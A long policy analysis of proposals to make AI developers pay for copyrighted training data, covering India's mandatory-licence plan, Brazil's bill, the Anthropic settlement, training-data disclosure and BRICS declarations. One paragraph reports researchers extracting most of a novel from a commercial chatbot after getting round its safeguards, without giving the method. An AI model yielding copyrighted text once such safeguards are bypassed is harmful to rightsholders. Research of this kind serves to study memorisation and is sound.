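The developer would pay a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue, excluding taxes, from the AI system trained on protected works. It would pay every year once the system earned money, so a start-up would owe nothing while it was still training a model. Developers already earning money from models trained on protected works would also have to pay.

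A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years. Its members would include senior officials, lawyers, economists, technical experts, and one representative each for the rightsholders and the developers. Anyone affected could challenge the rate in court. DPIIT does not suggest a figure.

The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Its members would be organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or film. Each developer would report what kinds of material it had used, and CRCAT would divide the payment among the classes in proportion to their use. The committee does not specify a unit for comparing different kinds of work, such as a film and a poem.

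Each member organisation would then pay the owners who had registered their works with it, whether or not they were members. Registration would record the date of each work, so that a song from 2026 would earn nothing from a model trained in 2024. The organisation could divide the money equally among registered works or give more to those it judged more valuable. If a class of works had no organisation, CRCAT would hold its share for three years and then put it into a welfare fund, which could pay for things such as studios and training.

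If a developer adapted a model using only news, the royalty for that stage would go only to owners of registered news articles. A developer that used some of its own material, or material it had licensed by contract, would pay a proportionally lower rate. If an owner sued over unpaid royalties and the developer denied having used other people's works, the developer would have to prove that it hadn't.

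India's electronics and information technology ministry supported the plan but wanted to exempt companies below a certain revenue. The committee refused, reasoning that a percentage of a small revenue is already a small payment.

Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, dissented. It proposed an exception that would let anyone with lawful access who acts in good faith mine text and data, for commercial or non-commercial purposes. Owners could opt out with a machine-readable notice on public websites, or through contract terms for material that is not public. The other members replied that small creators would not know how to opt out, and that a notice is lost once someone copies the text without its metadata. They added that an opt-out is of little use unless developers disclose everything they trained on, which the members considered too burdensome to require.

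The mandatory licence deals with the first two problems, because a poet gets paid without posting a notice. But she has to register, and if she does not know about opt-outs, she may not know about the register either. She would also lose the right to refuse, which matters if she objects to AI on principle, and newspapers would lose a bargaining tool.

Legal commentators have raised other objections. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* criticises the committee for creating new rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that come with them. It adds that the commerce ministry thought existing law adequate as recently as February 2024. *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) asks whether the royalty is really a tax. The royalty would be the same percentage whether a model had trained on a thousand Indian songs or a million, so it looks more like a tax on AI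 companies than a price for songs.

Basing the payment on global revenue is also open to dispute. A percentage of Indian revenue might raise little, because many of ChatGPT's Indian users pay nothing for it, as the Delhi judge noted in the ruling Thyagarajan reported. But other governments could also charge a percentage of global revenue. If India charged 2% and ten more countries did the same, a developer would owe 22% of its global revenue, mostly for the same training.

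The government has not adopted the plan. It extended the public consultation by 30 days, to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). An official said in December that the copyright law would change within three years (LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025)). The committee promised a second paper, on who owns what AI produces and who is liable for it, within two months of the first, but had not published it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

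The Delhi High Court weakened the committee's position in July, when the judge provisionally held that training counts as fair dealing. If that is right, a developer needs no licence and has little reason to pay for one. Parliament could still require payment by changing the act, but it would then have to address the argument, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026), that Indian copyright law does not cover training done abroad. If that argument succeeds, a developer would not need India's licence to train in Virginia.

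### Dividing the money

The rules for sharing money matter to creators as much as the rate. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI companies earn $1.5 billion a year in a country that charges them a 2% levy. The levy raises $30 million, which leaves $27 million to share after $3 million in administrative costs. Owners have registered 1.35 million texts, and developers have trained on each of them once.

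| Registered works (invented) | Words in each | Payment if every work counts equally | Payment by number of words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 novels | 80,000 | $20 | $480 |
| 800,000 news articles | 500 | $20 | $3 |
| 500,000 poems and song lyrics | 200 | $20 | $1.20 |

If every work counts equally, $27 million divided among 1.35 million works comes to $20 per work. News publishers get $16 million in total and novelists $1 million. If payment follows use, measured in words, the same $27 million is divided among the 4.5 billion words in the registered works, which comes to 0.6 cents per word. Novelists then get $24 million and news publishers $2.4 million.

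Paying the same amount for every work is cheap to administer, because the society needs only a list of works, but people could exploit it. A novelist who registered forty chapters as separate works would get $800 instead of $20. People could also register texts that a chatbot wrote in seconds. DPIIT expects fake and duplicate claims and wants societies to filter them with technical tools, which would increase administrative costs.

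Counting words is harder to manipulate but does not measure value. A short, accurate report on a flood may be more useful to a chatbot's users than several chapters of a novel. Ideally, each owner's share would reflect how much their work improved the model. Economists have a formula for this, the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds across all possible combinations of contributors. With 1.35 million works, there are far too many combinations to calculate, so anyone using the formula has to approximate. The Indian committee concluded that no such method yet works reliably for large generative models.

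It suggested popularity as a substitute. In its example, a society scores works on web traffic, past licences, citations, awards and social media, then gives 60% of the money to the top group, 30% to the middle and 10% to the bottom. If a tenth of the works in the invented pool were in the top group and six tenths in the bottom, each top work would receive $120 and each bottom work $3.33. Popular authors would receive more even if their books had been no more useful for training than other books.

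### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

These sums are small compared with the best-known payment to authors by an AI company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claim in *Bartz* over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. The author and publisher share the money for many of these books. In the invented example, a novel would take more than six years to earn $3,100 if paid by word count, and 155 years under equal shares.

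The comparison is misleading, though, because $3,100 was not a price for training. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so Anthropic faced damages only for acquiring and keeping pirated copies. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per book without proof of loss, depending on how deliberate the infringement was. For 482,000 books, that meant between about $360 million and $72 billion. A company facing damages in that range will pay far more to avoid a trial than it would offer for a licence.

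The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct. Unlike a licence, it gives the company no permission to train on the books in future, and Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic could have avoided the claim by buying second-hand copies, at a few dollars for a novel, and scanning them, which Alsup had accepted as lawful.

The HarperCollins offer of $5,000 for three years is a similar amount but better evidence of a licence price. However, it was for books that one buyer wanted, and nobody knows what that buyer would have paid for the 500,000th book on its list.

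The settlement also left out most foreign authors whose books were in the pirate libraries. It covered only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office, which American publishers do routinely but publishers in Brazil or India rarely do. The 482,000 books covered were a small part of the more than seven million files Anthropic had downloaded, though many of those files were duplicates.

### Finding out whose work a developer used

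The plaintiffs in *Bartz* could make a list because the lawsuit gave them access to Anthropic's files. Most authors have no such access. Without it, an owner cannot tell whom to bill, and a collecting society that wants to pay by use cannot measure that use.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small firms. They don't have to list individual works.

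A large newspaper can probably find its domain on such a list, but the novelist in Recife probably can't find her books, which may have reached the dataset through a pirate library or a fan's website. She might learn from the summary that the developer used a certain collection of books, which she could then search if it is public.

Brazil's bill takes a similar approach. Article 62 would require developers to publish a summary of the protected content they used on an easily accessible website, subject to trade secrets, with the details left to later regulations. The usefulness of the right to payment would depend on those regulations, because an author could not show that she was owed anything if they required only categories such as "books" and "news". The Indian committee asks for little more than categories, sources and types of content, but its plan needs less detail because the developer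 pays the same percentage regardless of whose works it used.

Developers object that a full list of training data would reveal trade secrets and be impractical for billions of pages. The trade secrets objection has some weight, because the choice and mixture of data partly determines how well a model performs. A developer could address it by giving the list to a collecting society or regulator in confidence. The practical objection is weaker for books, music and films, which often carry standard identification numbers, than for web pages whose authors are unknown.

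If developers won't say what a model was trained on, researchers can try to find out by testing it. One method, membership inference, looks for texts that the model predicts unusually well, which may mean it was trained on them. But models also predict clichés and other simple prose well, so the tester needs to know how well the model would have predicted a text without training on it.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested, under favourable conditions, how well one can tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They trained many models themselves, with and without particular texts, so they knew the right answers and had a baseline. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, their strong attack stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. That is better than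 chance but much too weak to prove a claim for one text, and an author would not have her own set of comparison models.

Whole books give a tester more evidence than short passages. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), by Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, tested OpenAI's models on 34 technical books. The models had to pick the original passage from a set that also contained three paraphrases of it. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the same scale for passages behind the paywall, which suggests that it had trained on them. The sample was small, O'Reilly owns the company that published the books, and the test found no such sign for the smaller GPT-4o Mini.

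Getting a model to reproduce a book is much stronger evidence. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but that most models had not memorised most of the books tested. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported tests of commercial chatbots in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They recovered almost 96% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, and 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1.

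These results can prove that a model used a work, but not that it didn't. A model may be unable to repeat a line of a book it trained on once, and is more likely to repeat Harry Potter because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. Payment based on extraction would therefore go mainly to authors who are already famous. Other authors must rely on the developer's records, or on a rule such as the Indian committee's, which would make the developer show that it did not use the work.

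### Losses and licence income

The most widely quoted estimate of creators' losses comes from a December 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, paid for by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies. The study projected that by 2028 generative AI would put 24% of music creators' income and 21% of film and television creators' income at risk, with losses totalling €22 billion over five years. These forecasts depend on assumptions about how far audiences and clients will switch to AI material. CISAC's members also benefit from a high estimate, because they would collect the money if governments introduced payment.

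The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members in January 2024. About a quarter of the illustrators and more than a third of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI, though people who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. A study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou avoids this problem by using records from Upwork, a website for freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to it got 2% fewer jobs a month than others and earned about 5% less.

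Such losses are a poor guide to what developers should pay for training data. A translator who loses a client to cheaper machine translation would have lost him even if the developer had licensed every text in its dataset, and her own translations may never have been in it. A licence fee would go to the owners of the texts, but a levy could help her if the rules directed some of the money to people in affected occupations, as Senftleben's social funds might.

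Income from licences is easier to document, though mostly for large companies. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, signed in May 2024, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. That would be about $50 million a year for a group with annual revenue of around $10 billion. The academic publisher Wiley reported $40 million from AI licences in the year to April 2025, a little over 2% of its revenue. Neither figure shows how much reached the people who wrote the material.

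DPIIT relies on an economic report commissioned by the European Parliament, which has less to gain from a particular royalty rate. The report recommends a statutory licence with regular reviews, set at the lowest royalty that keeps creators supplying new work. It also finds that creators do best at a moderate rate, not the highest.

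## Whether developing countries gain from requiring payment

A payment rule can help authors and still leave their country worse off, for instance if most of the money goes abroad while local companies bear the cost. The BRICS leaders did not explain why they expected payment to help developing countries. Their reasoning, as far as one can reconstruct it from the AI statement and from later arguments for payment, has five premises:

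1. AI companies earn money from works and data that come from developing countries.
2. The people who supplied them get little or nothing in return.
3. Governments can make the companies pay.
4. Much of the money would reach local creators.
5. The gain would exceed the cost to local AI developers and users.

Fairly good evidence shows that AI companies use such works and seldom pay for them. It is much less certain whether a payment requirement could be enforced, how the money would be divided and what the requirement would cost the country.

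### What companies take and what they give back

Many AI developers start from the web archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. About 43% of its pages are in English, 2% in Portuguese and 0.2% in Hindi. Text from any one developing country may therefore add little to a model's general abilities, but a model learns to write good Hindi largely from Hindi text, and that ability has commercial value. India has about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to The New Publishing Standard.

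Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy institute that opposes the mandatory licence proposed in India, points out that many AI companies are spending to gain market share with no visible path to profitability. These companies would owe a royalty on revenue even if they made no profit.

Few publishers in developing countries have licensing contracts with AI companies. The Indian news agency ANI asked OpenAI for $7.5 million, and the dispute went to court. One objection to requiring payment is that these countries already receive cheap or free AI in return. The Delhi judge in ANI's case listed translation, support for education and research, and tools for people with disabilities among ChatGPT's benefits, according to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*. In November 2025 OpenAI also began offering Indians a free year of one of its paid plans.

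These benefits are relevant to whether India gains, but not enough to show whether its creators get a fair deal. A translator who has lost half her clients gets the same free chatbot as people who have lost no work.

### Whether learning from a work deserves pay

Some developers argue that they owe nothing because a model only learns from works. Flux Labs, an Indian AI start-up, joined ANI's case on OpenAI's side and argued that extracting "non-expressive elements" for training should not count as infringement, the law firm CMS reports. Such elements might include grammar, facts and patterns in how words occur together. IPRMENTLAW's *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI* goes further, arguing that training does not fall under any of the exclusive rights in India's Copyright Act. People also learn from works in this way, and a law student who reads textbooks does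 not owe their authors a share of her later fees.

But a student cannot advise 100 million people a week, as an AI model can, and she rarely puts the people who wrote her textbooks out of work. DPIIT, the Indian department whose committee proposed the licence, relies on this difference. The committee warns that if training is free, authors will have to compete with models built on their own works, which would weaken the incentive to create and eventually lead people to produce too little. Critics reply that the committee offers no evidence. Scaria, a law professor, notes that the authors who sued in *Kadrey* had no data on market harm either, despite strong hints from the judge.

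The criticism of the committee is fair, but there is some evidence that some people share less when their work becomes training data. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), the economist Christian Peukert and colleagues studied Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 of its images as a dataset for AI. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset then left the site at a higher rate than others and uploaded fewer new pictures. The study does not show that they took fewer photographs, and people who were already giving their pictures away may not behave like professional novelists.

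A government could charge AI companies even if training infringed nobody's copyright. Scaria accepts this but would rather call the charge an AI tax and spread the money more widely. His preference is reasonable if training does not harm authors, because a government would then have no special reason to give the money to authors rather than to schools.

### Making foreign companies pay

Governments can collect most easily from companies with offices and bank accounts in the country, as Google, Meta and Microsoft have in India and Brazil. The Delhi court found that it could hear the case against OpenAI even though the company's servers are abroad. According to Intepat, Indian law lets copyright owners sue where they do business, and the judge also considered that OpenAI aims its services at users across India.

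A royalty on AI revenue would probably meet the same resistance as earlier charges on foreign technology companies. From 2016 India collected 6% of what its businesses paid these companies for online advertising, but it abolished the charge in April 2025, during trade talks with the United States. Canada dropped its digital services tax two months later, after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that includes digital trade. Nasscom, whose members include Google and Microsoft, already calls the proposed royalty a "tax or levy on innovation", according to a news report on LexisNexis.

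Governments therefore have legal means to collect payment, at least from companies with assets or business in the country. It is harder to predict whether a government would keep using them if threatened with tariffs.

### Who would receive the money

Large foreign publishers could end up with most of the money. Suppose a country had $27 million to share, as in the earlier invented example, and divided it according to each language's share of Common Crawl. Owners of English text would receive $11.6 million and owners of Hindi text $54,000. Some of the English text comes from India. Only registered owners would be paid, but large foreign publishers have staff who can handle registration. Brazil, India and China already pay foreigners several times more for intellectual property than they receive, though those figures also cover patents, software and brands.

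Whether a developing country gains depends heavily on how the money is divided. Brazilians mostly listen to Brazilian music, so a collecting society that divided money according to what people in Brazil play would keep much more of it in the country than one that counted words on the web. Brazil's bill would also exclude many foreigners from payment, which may conflict with the Berne Convention.

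Money kept in the country may not reach ordinary creators. Scaria expects only big music labels and major publishers to benefit from the Indian plan. Takshashila cites the lawyer Rahul Matthan, who expects much of the revenue to sit in a "black box" from which most individual artists could not claim a share. It also cites, as a warning, an Indian labour welfare fund with 52 billion rupees that officials collected but did not pay out.

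DPIIT cites an estimate that India's informal music industry, which includes folk musicians, employs more than 14 million people. If they shared the whole $27 million equally, each would get less than $2. Supporters of payment can reply that even a small royalty establishes a right, and that the sums would grow with AI revenue. But a few organised industries would probably gain the most at first.

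### When the country as a whole gains

In the invented example, a 2% levy on $1.5 billion of AI revenue raises $30 million, a tenth of which goes to administration. If foreign companies earn $1.4 billion of this revenue and local companies earn $100 million, the country's gain is what local creators receive minus the $2 million that local companies pay.

| Situation (invented) | Foreign companies pay | Local companies pay | Local creators receive | Country's gain or loss |
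|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays, and local creators get half | $28 million | $2 million | $13.5 million | gain of $11.5 million |
| Everyone pays, and local creators get 5% | $28 million | $2 million | $1.35 million | loss of $0.65 million |
| Only local companies pay, and local creators get half | nothing | $2 million | $0.9 million | loss of $1.1 million |

If everyone pays, the country gains as long as local creators receive more than about 7.4% of the money. If foreign companies avoid paying, the country loses however it divides the money, because local companies fund the whole scheme and part of their money goes to administration.

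The table omits two possible losses. Foreign companies might raise their local prices, which would pass part of the levy on to local customers. They might also withdraw products or offer worse ones. If the country had 100 million users, a gain of $11.5 million would come to less than 12 cents each per year, and most of them would lose far more than that if a good chatbot were withdrawn. The argument for payment therefore depends on foreign companies staying.

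Economic theory does not settle the question either. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans compared copyright protection with free use. He found that either rule can be better when training a model requires so many works that its developer cannot negotiate with every owner. Which rule is better depends on how much harm the owners suffer and how much their works improve the model.

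### Whether companies would leave or drop local works

Takshashila expects some global AI developers to leave India if it adopts the mandatory licence. It cites Canada, where it says platforms turned off news after a law required them to pay publishers for links. Meta did block news on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, but Google agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year. A search engine needs news more than a social network does. Brazil had a similar experience over privacy in 2024, when Meta suspended some AI tools but accepted the regulator's conditions within two months.

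An AI company would have good reason to stay in a market as large as India, but the size of the charge matters. The Indian committee wants a percentage of global revenue. If a company earned 5% of its revenue in India and the rate were 2%, the royalty would take 40% of its Indian revenue. In a country that supplied 0.5% of its revenue, the same charge would be four times what the company earned there, and the company would leave. Only a very large market could impose such a rule, so Ethiopia could not simply copy the Indian proposal.

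Takshashila also predicts that developers would leave because they would have to disclose their training data in detail. That seems mistaken, since the committee rejected full disclosure as too burdensome.

A company could also stay but leave local works out of its training data. Takshashila warns that India would then import models that do not understand the country. Companies do sometimes exclude a publisher. For example, Intepat notes that OpenAI blocked its crawlers from ANI's website and kept the site out of ChatGPT's search.

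Whether a company would drop a whole language depends on how a government sets the charge. If each work has its own price, as in the negotiated licences that Brazil's bill envisages, a developer can save money by leaving out Portuguese short stories. The Indian plan instead charges a flat percentage of revenue, so a developer that already uses other protected works would pay the same with or without Hindi poems. In this respect, the Indian plan is better for small languages.

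### The burden on local developers

A charge on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. A 2% charge takes half the profit of a company with a 4% profit margin, but a tenth of the profit of one with a 20% margin. Takshashila describes the charge as a penalty on Indian start-ups that want to sell abroad and expects some to move to Singapore or the United States.

Yet Takshashila concedes that the plan would probably benefit Indian companies that build models, because they would get access to data while rivals with larger revenues paid much more. Takshashila worries more about the many Indian companies that build applications on other people's models, because they would have fewer models to choose from if foreign developers left.

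Individual licences could be harder on small developers than a statutory licence. OpenAI can afford an agreement worth about $50 million a year with a single news group, but a start-up in Bengaluru cannot. According to research cited by DPIIT, newcomers would fall back on material that is easy to obtain and legally safe, and such material is often biased.

Thyagarajan reports that the Delhi judge refused ANI's request for an injunction, saying an injunction would be "detrimental to the growth of AI", particularly to language models under development in India. But an injunction would have stopped OpenAI from using ANI's articles, whereas a royalty would let it keep using them for a fee. His remark is therefore weaker evidence against a royalty than against a rule that requires permission.

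### Protection and access in the same statement

The BRICS leaders also write in their AI statement that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They call for easier access to the technology and its "critical components". They encourage open-source development, in which anyone may use and change what a developer publishes, and "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", meaning general models that others can adapt. They want international cooperation on training with multilingual datasets.

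Cheap training material would help with all of these, and requiring payment makes it more expensive. The conflict is greatest for open-source projects. The leaders want researchers to be able to "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems, which is easier if they can see the training data. But a publisher that licensed its novels to a project for training would probably not let the project post them online for other researchers to check.

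Payment requirements also work poorly for models that anyone can download for free. A fee set as a percentage of revenue raises nothing from a free download. With a fixed price per work, the developer would owe money before it had earned any, which could end small open-source projects. A government could charge local companies that sell services built on a downloaded model, but the cost would then fall on those companies rather than the developer.

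The leaders partly settled which aim comes first by making access to data subject to intellectual property law and requiring open-source development to be "in line with national policies and priorities". A member can therefore have strong copyright protection without contradicting the AI statement. But the leaders did not say how developers in poorer countries should obtain works they cannot afford.

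Not all useful data raises this problem. Old books are out of copyright, and governments can release their own documents. India's AIKosh platform held 1,400 datasets in July 2025 and lets contributors decide who may download them, according to DPIIT. India's electronics ministry published a handbook on sharing data for AI training in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Such arrangements can widen access without weakening copyright, but they do little for a developer that needs recent novels or journalism.

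### China, Brazil and India

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leading makers of downloadable models, so China gains when other countries adopt them. At the BRICS summit in September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed supporting an open AI community in the group, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS*. A rule requiring permission for every work would be costly for Chinese developers. A royalty on revenue would hurt them less than it would hurt OpenAI, because they give many of their models away. China could therefore tolerate royalties elsewhere in BRICS more easily than strict permission rules.

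Brazil is one of the world's ten largest markets for recorded music and imports most of the AI it uses, so it has more to gain than China from requiring payment, as long as foreign companies pay. But Brazil also wants its own models, and its AI plan for 2024 to 2028 includes about 23 billion reais of planned investment, some of it in Portuguese-language models. Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio who studies digital policy in BRICS, thinks Brazil should help shape Xi's proposal. The benefits of open models depend on which components their developers share and on what terms, and Brazil would still need computers, data and skilled people.

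Brazil's bill could work against those plans. A Brazilian company that trained its own model on Brazilian books would have to pay for them. A competitor that downloaded a Chinese model trained on the same books would owe nothing if it did no training of its own. The Chinese developer might owe money in principle, but it would be hard to charge if it had no office or sales in Brazil. The bill could favour imported models over the local ones that the government wants to support. At a debate in the Brazilian Congress in August 2026, experts and officials wanted protection for journalism and copyright that did not hold back innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

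India has strong interests on both sides. DPIIT cites an estimate that the country's media and entertainment sector was worth $29.4 billion in 2024, or 0.73% of the economy. The government has also approved more than 103 billion rupees, roughly $1.2 billion, for AI development. It offers developers subsidised use of 38,231 specialised processors and chose four start-ups in a first round to build Indian models. Its huge number of users gives India more power to make foreign companies pay than any other BRICS member has, except perhaps China. India also has more local developers to protect than Brazil does, which may be why its committee insisted on access as well as payment.

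Smaller members have less to bargain with. Losing its Ethiopian customers would hardly affect an AI company, and cheap material is worth more to Ethiopian developers than the royalties Ethiopian publishers can expect to earn. Ethiopia would probably gain more from the leaders' promises of access than from its own payment rule.

### Whether a statutory licence eases the conflict

A statutory licence gives AI developers access to works and requires them to pay. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls the Indian plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to require payment for AI training. The plan eases the conflict between access and payment for local developers that need local works, because a start-up could train on the same newspapers as Google without negotiating with their publishers.

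The mandatory licence proposed by India's DPIIT committee would take away the owner's right to refuse. *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, from the Indian digital rights organisation SFLC.in, instead asks that developers get a creator's consent, pay up front, and pay royalties once they have revenue. It would keep the mandatory licence only for public-interest uses such as education, healthcare and non-commercial research. Creators would no longer bear the risk that an AI company fails before it earns anything. But upfront payments would be hardest on start-ups, which the committee wanted to avoid.

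The Motion Picture Association, which represents large film studios, wanted India to keep its copyright law unchanged and concentrate on voluntary licensing. Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* warns that foreign copyright owners might also stop licensing works into India if doing so meant they had to allow AI training on them. Indian readers and students would then lose access to those works too.

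Takshashila prefers the opt-out rule that Nasscom proposed. It suggests that small creators form cooperatives to manage their opt-outs and negotiate on their behalf. This would preserve choice without the government setting a price, but somebody would have to organise the cooperatives, and creators who didn't join one would still get nothing.

It is unclear what counts as "lawful access" under the Indian plan. Scaria gives the example of a subscriber to a database of law articles whose contract allows only personal reading. She might not be allowed to train a model on the articles, especially if the database company sells a separate and much more expensive licence for AI. If she were not, owners of valuable archives could still charge what they liked, and the plan's licence would mainly open up works that were already free to read.

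The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) observes in a joint statement that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability, and suggests multilingual models trained on "developing-world contexts". A shared public model of this kind would need books, news and songs in dozens of languages, which a statutory licence could make available. But if the academies gave the model away, the plan's royalty on revenue would bring authors nothing unless governments paid it themselves.

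## What BRICS governments did with the call after Rio

BRICS governments have kept discussing payment for authors since the Rio summit, but no agreement they have announced requires a member to make AI companies pay. Their foreign ministers promised in September 2025 to implement the AI statement, but did not mention copyright in their own paragraph on AI. Payment came up again in August 2026, when the culture ministers met in Bhopal, India.

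### The foreign ministers' promise

BRICS foreign ministers met in New York on 26 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. India chaired the meeting because it was due to chair BRICS in 2026. In a joint statement (BRICS, 2025), the ministers "reaffirmed their commitment to implementing" the decisions and declarations adopted in Rio, and they named the AI statement among them.

"Implementing" is firmer wording than the leaders' statement that the guidelines "should be applied". But it is hard to say what implementing the copyright passage involves, because the leaders let each country decide how much protection is enough. The ministers did not ask anyone to report on progress.

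The foreign ministers' paragraph on AI, one of 59 in the statement, covers privacy, data protection, access to the resources needed for AI, and linguistic and cultural diversity. It does not mention copyright or payment. The leaders had pledged in Rio to promote their shared approach in international forums, so the ministers passed up an early chance to do so at the most important one. The omission does not mean the governments had changed their minds, because foreign ministries negotiate over the UN's role in AI, while culture ministries and intellectual property offices usually handle copyright.

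The same ministers did support the "fair, equitable sharing of benefits" from genetic resources, such as a plant compound that a company turns into a medicine. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty, already contains that principle, so diplomats can repeat wording that their governments accepted long ago. They have no equivalent treaty to quote on AI training.

At their next full meeting, in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, the ministers struggled to agree on a common position. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran had retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases, which left two BRICS members, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, in an awkward position. India issued a chair's statement and outcome document (BRICS, 2026), but the ministers did not adopt it as a joint declaration. *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East*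 (Defence24, 2026) attributes this failure to their differences over the region. On AI, the ministers stressed opportunities for growth and wider access to AI resources, according to *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (The Mainstream, 2026).

### Copyright on the culture agenda

The officials who work on culture were more interested in authors. India chose three priorities for their meetings in 2026, and the first was the creative economy and "Copyright in the Age of AI", according to slides in India's Ministry of Culture's *BRICS Culture Working Group Meeting 2026* (2026). The others were heritage, including the return of cultural property, and the links between culture, climate and sustainable development. Delegates from the ten undisputed members discussed the priorities online at the end of April. (The slides count Saudi Arabia as an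 eleventh member but do not list it among those taking part.)

The officials met again in Varanasi on 4 and 5 June and held a panel on copyright and ethical AI. The Indian ministry's summary, carried in ThePrint's *Ethical use of AI in creative economy, copyright protection discussed* (2026), refers to copyright protection, ethics and "cultural attribution" but not to payment. Attribution means naming the people or tradition behind a work. If an image generator produced a sari pattern in the style of Varanasi's silk weavers, attribution would credit the weavers for the style but would not pay them.

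On 1 June Vivek Aggarwal, the top official in India's culture ministry, was asked about the disputes in other BRICS meetings. He said India would do its best to reach a joint communiqué, but that this depended on how much consensus it could build.

The last working group meeting opened in Bhopal on 5 August. Delegates discussed a proposal for sub-working groups on the creative economy, copyright and AI, as Free Press Journal's *BRICS Culture Working Group Begins In Bhopal With Focus On AI* (2026) reports. They also considered a BRICS artist registry and a repository of traditional knowledge.

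A small sub-working group of copyright officials could keep work on the subject going when the BRICS chair changes each January. For instance, the officials could compare Brazil's bill with India's proposed licence and work out whether a collecting society in one country could pass money to authors in another. They could not set a payment rate or require any government to adopt one.

It is unclear whether the ministers approved the idea. Neither of the fuller news accounts of their decisions, three days later, mentions the sub-groups.

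### The Bhopal Declaration

Ten members and four partner countries (Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Thailand) took part in the culture ministers' meeting on 8 August and adopted a joint text, the Bhopal Declaration. India's culture minister, Gajendra Singh Shekhawat, told reporters that it deals with transparency and "fair and equitable remuneration" for the use of copyright-protected works in AI systems, according to ThePrint's *BRICS Culture Ministers' Meeting adopts 'Bhopal Declaration' for cultural cooperation* (2026).

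Other accounts agree on the subject. TV BRICS's *BRICS countries adopt Bhopal Declaration on Cultural Cooperation* mentions copyright protection, transparency and "fair remuneration for rights holders". It relies on the Indian news agency ANI, whose own report, *BRICS Culture Ministers Adopt Bhopal Declaration* (2026), also highlights AI and copyright. ANI is suing OpenAI in Delhi, so it has an interest in the matter, but ThePrint's story came from a different agency, PTI.

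All of this is paraphrase, which can obscure the verb, the most important word in a diplomatic text. The minister's summary doesn't show whether ministers who "address" remuneration called on governments to secure it or only agreed to share their experience of it, as their predecessors did in Brasília in May 2025.

In their copyright passage, the BRICS leaders asked for protection only against "unauthorized" AI use, whereas Shekhawat spoke of the use of protected works without that qualification. If his phrasing follows the text closely, an author could have a claim to payment under that text even where training is lawful.

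The word "equitable" may also be significant. In copyright treaties, "equitable remuneration" usually means a right to be paid for a use that the rights holder cannot forbid. Under the Rome Convention of 1961, for example, a radio station that plays a commercial record may owe a single equitable payment to the performers, the record producer or both, even if they have no right to stop the broadcast. Applied to AI, this would resemble India's mandatory licence more than the negotiated licences in Brazil's bill. But the minister may have used "fair and equitable" in its ordinary sense, as UN documents often do.

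Fifteen days earlier, the Delhi High Court had provisionally sided with OpenAI against ANI, finding that existing Indian law did not require payment for AI use. The ruling makes it harder for India to present its own law as a model while promoting such payment abroad.

Shekhawat insisted that the text was more than a statement of intent and had specific objectives and a roadmap, according to Prokerala's *Consensus reached on return of stolen cultural assets at BRICS meeting* (2026). Prokerala's *BRICS cultural conference concludes with 'Bhopal Declaration'* (2026) adds that the ministers set time-bound targets for the first time. That would be a real advance on Rio if any of the targets concerned payment, but ThePrint and TV BRICS do not report a deadline for payment. The minister gave more detail on other subjects, above all the return of stolen antiquities, nearly 1,000 of which India hoped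 to recover by the end of the year.

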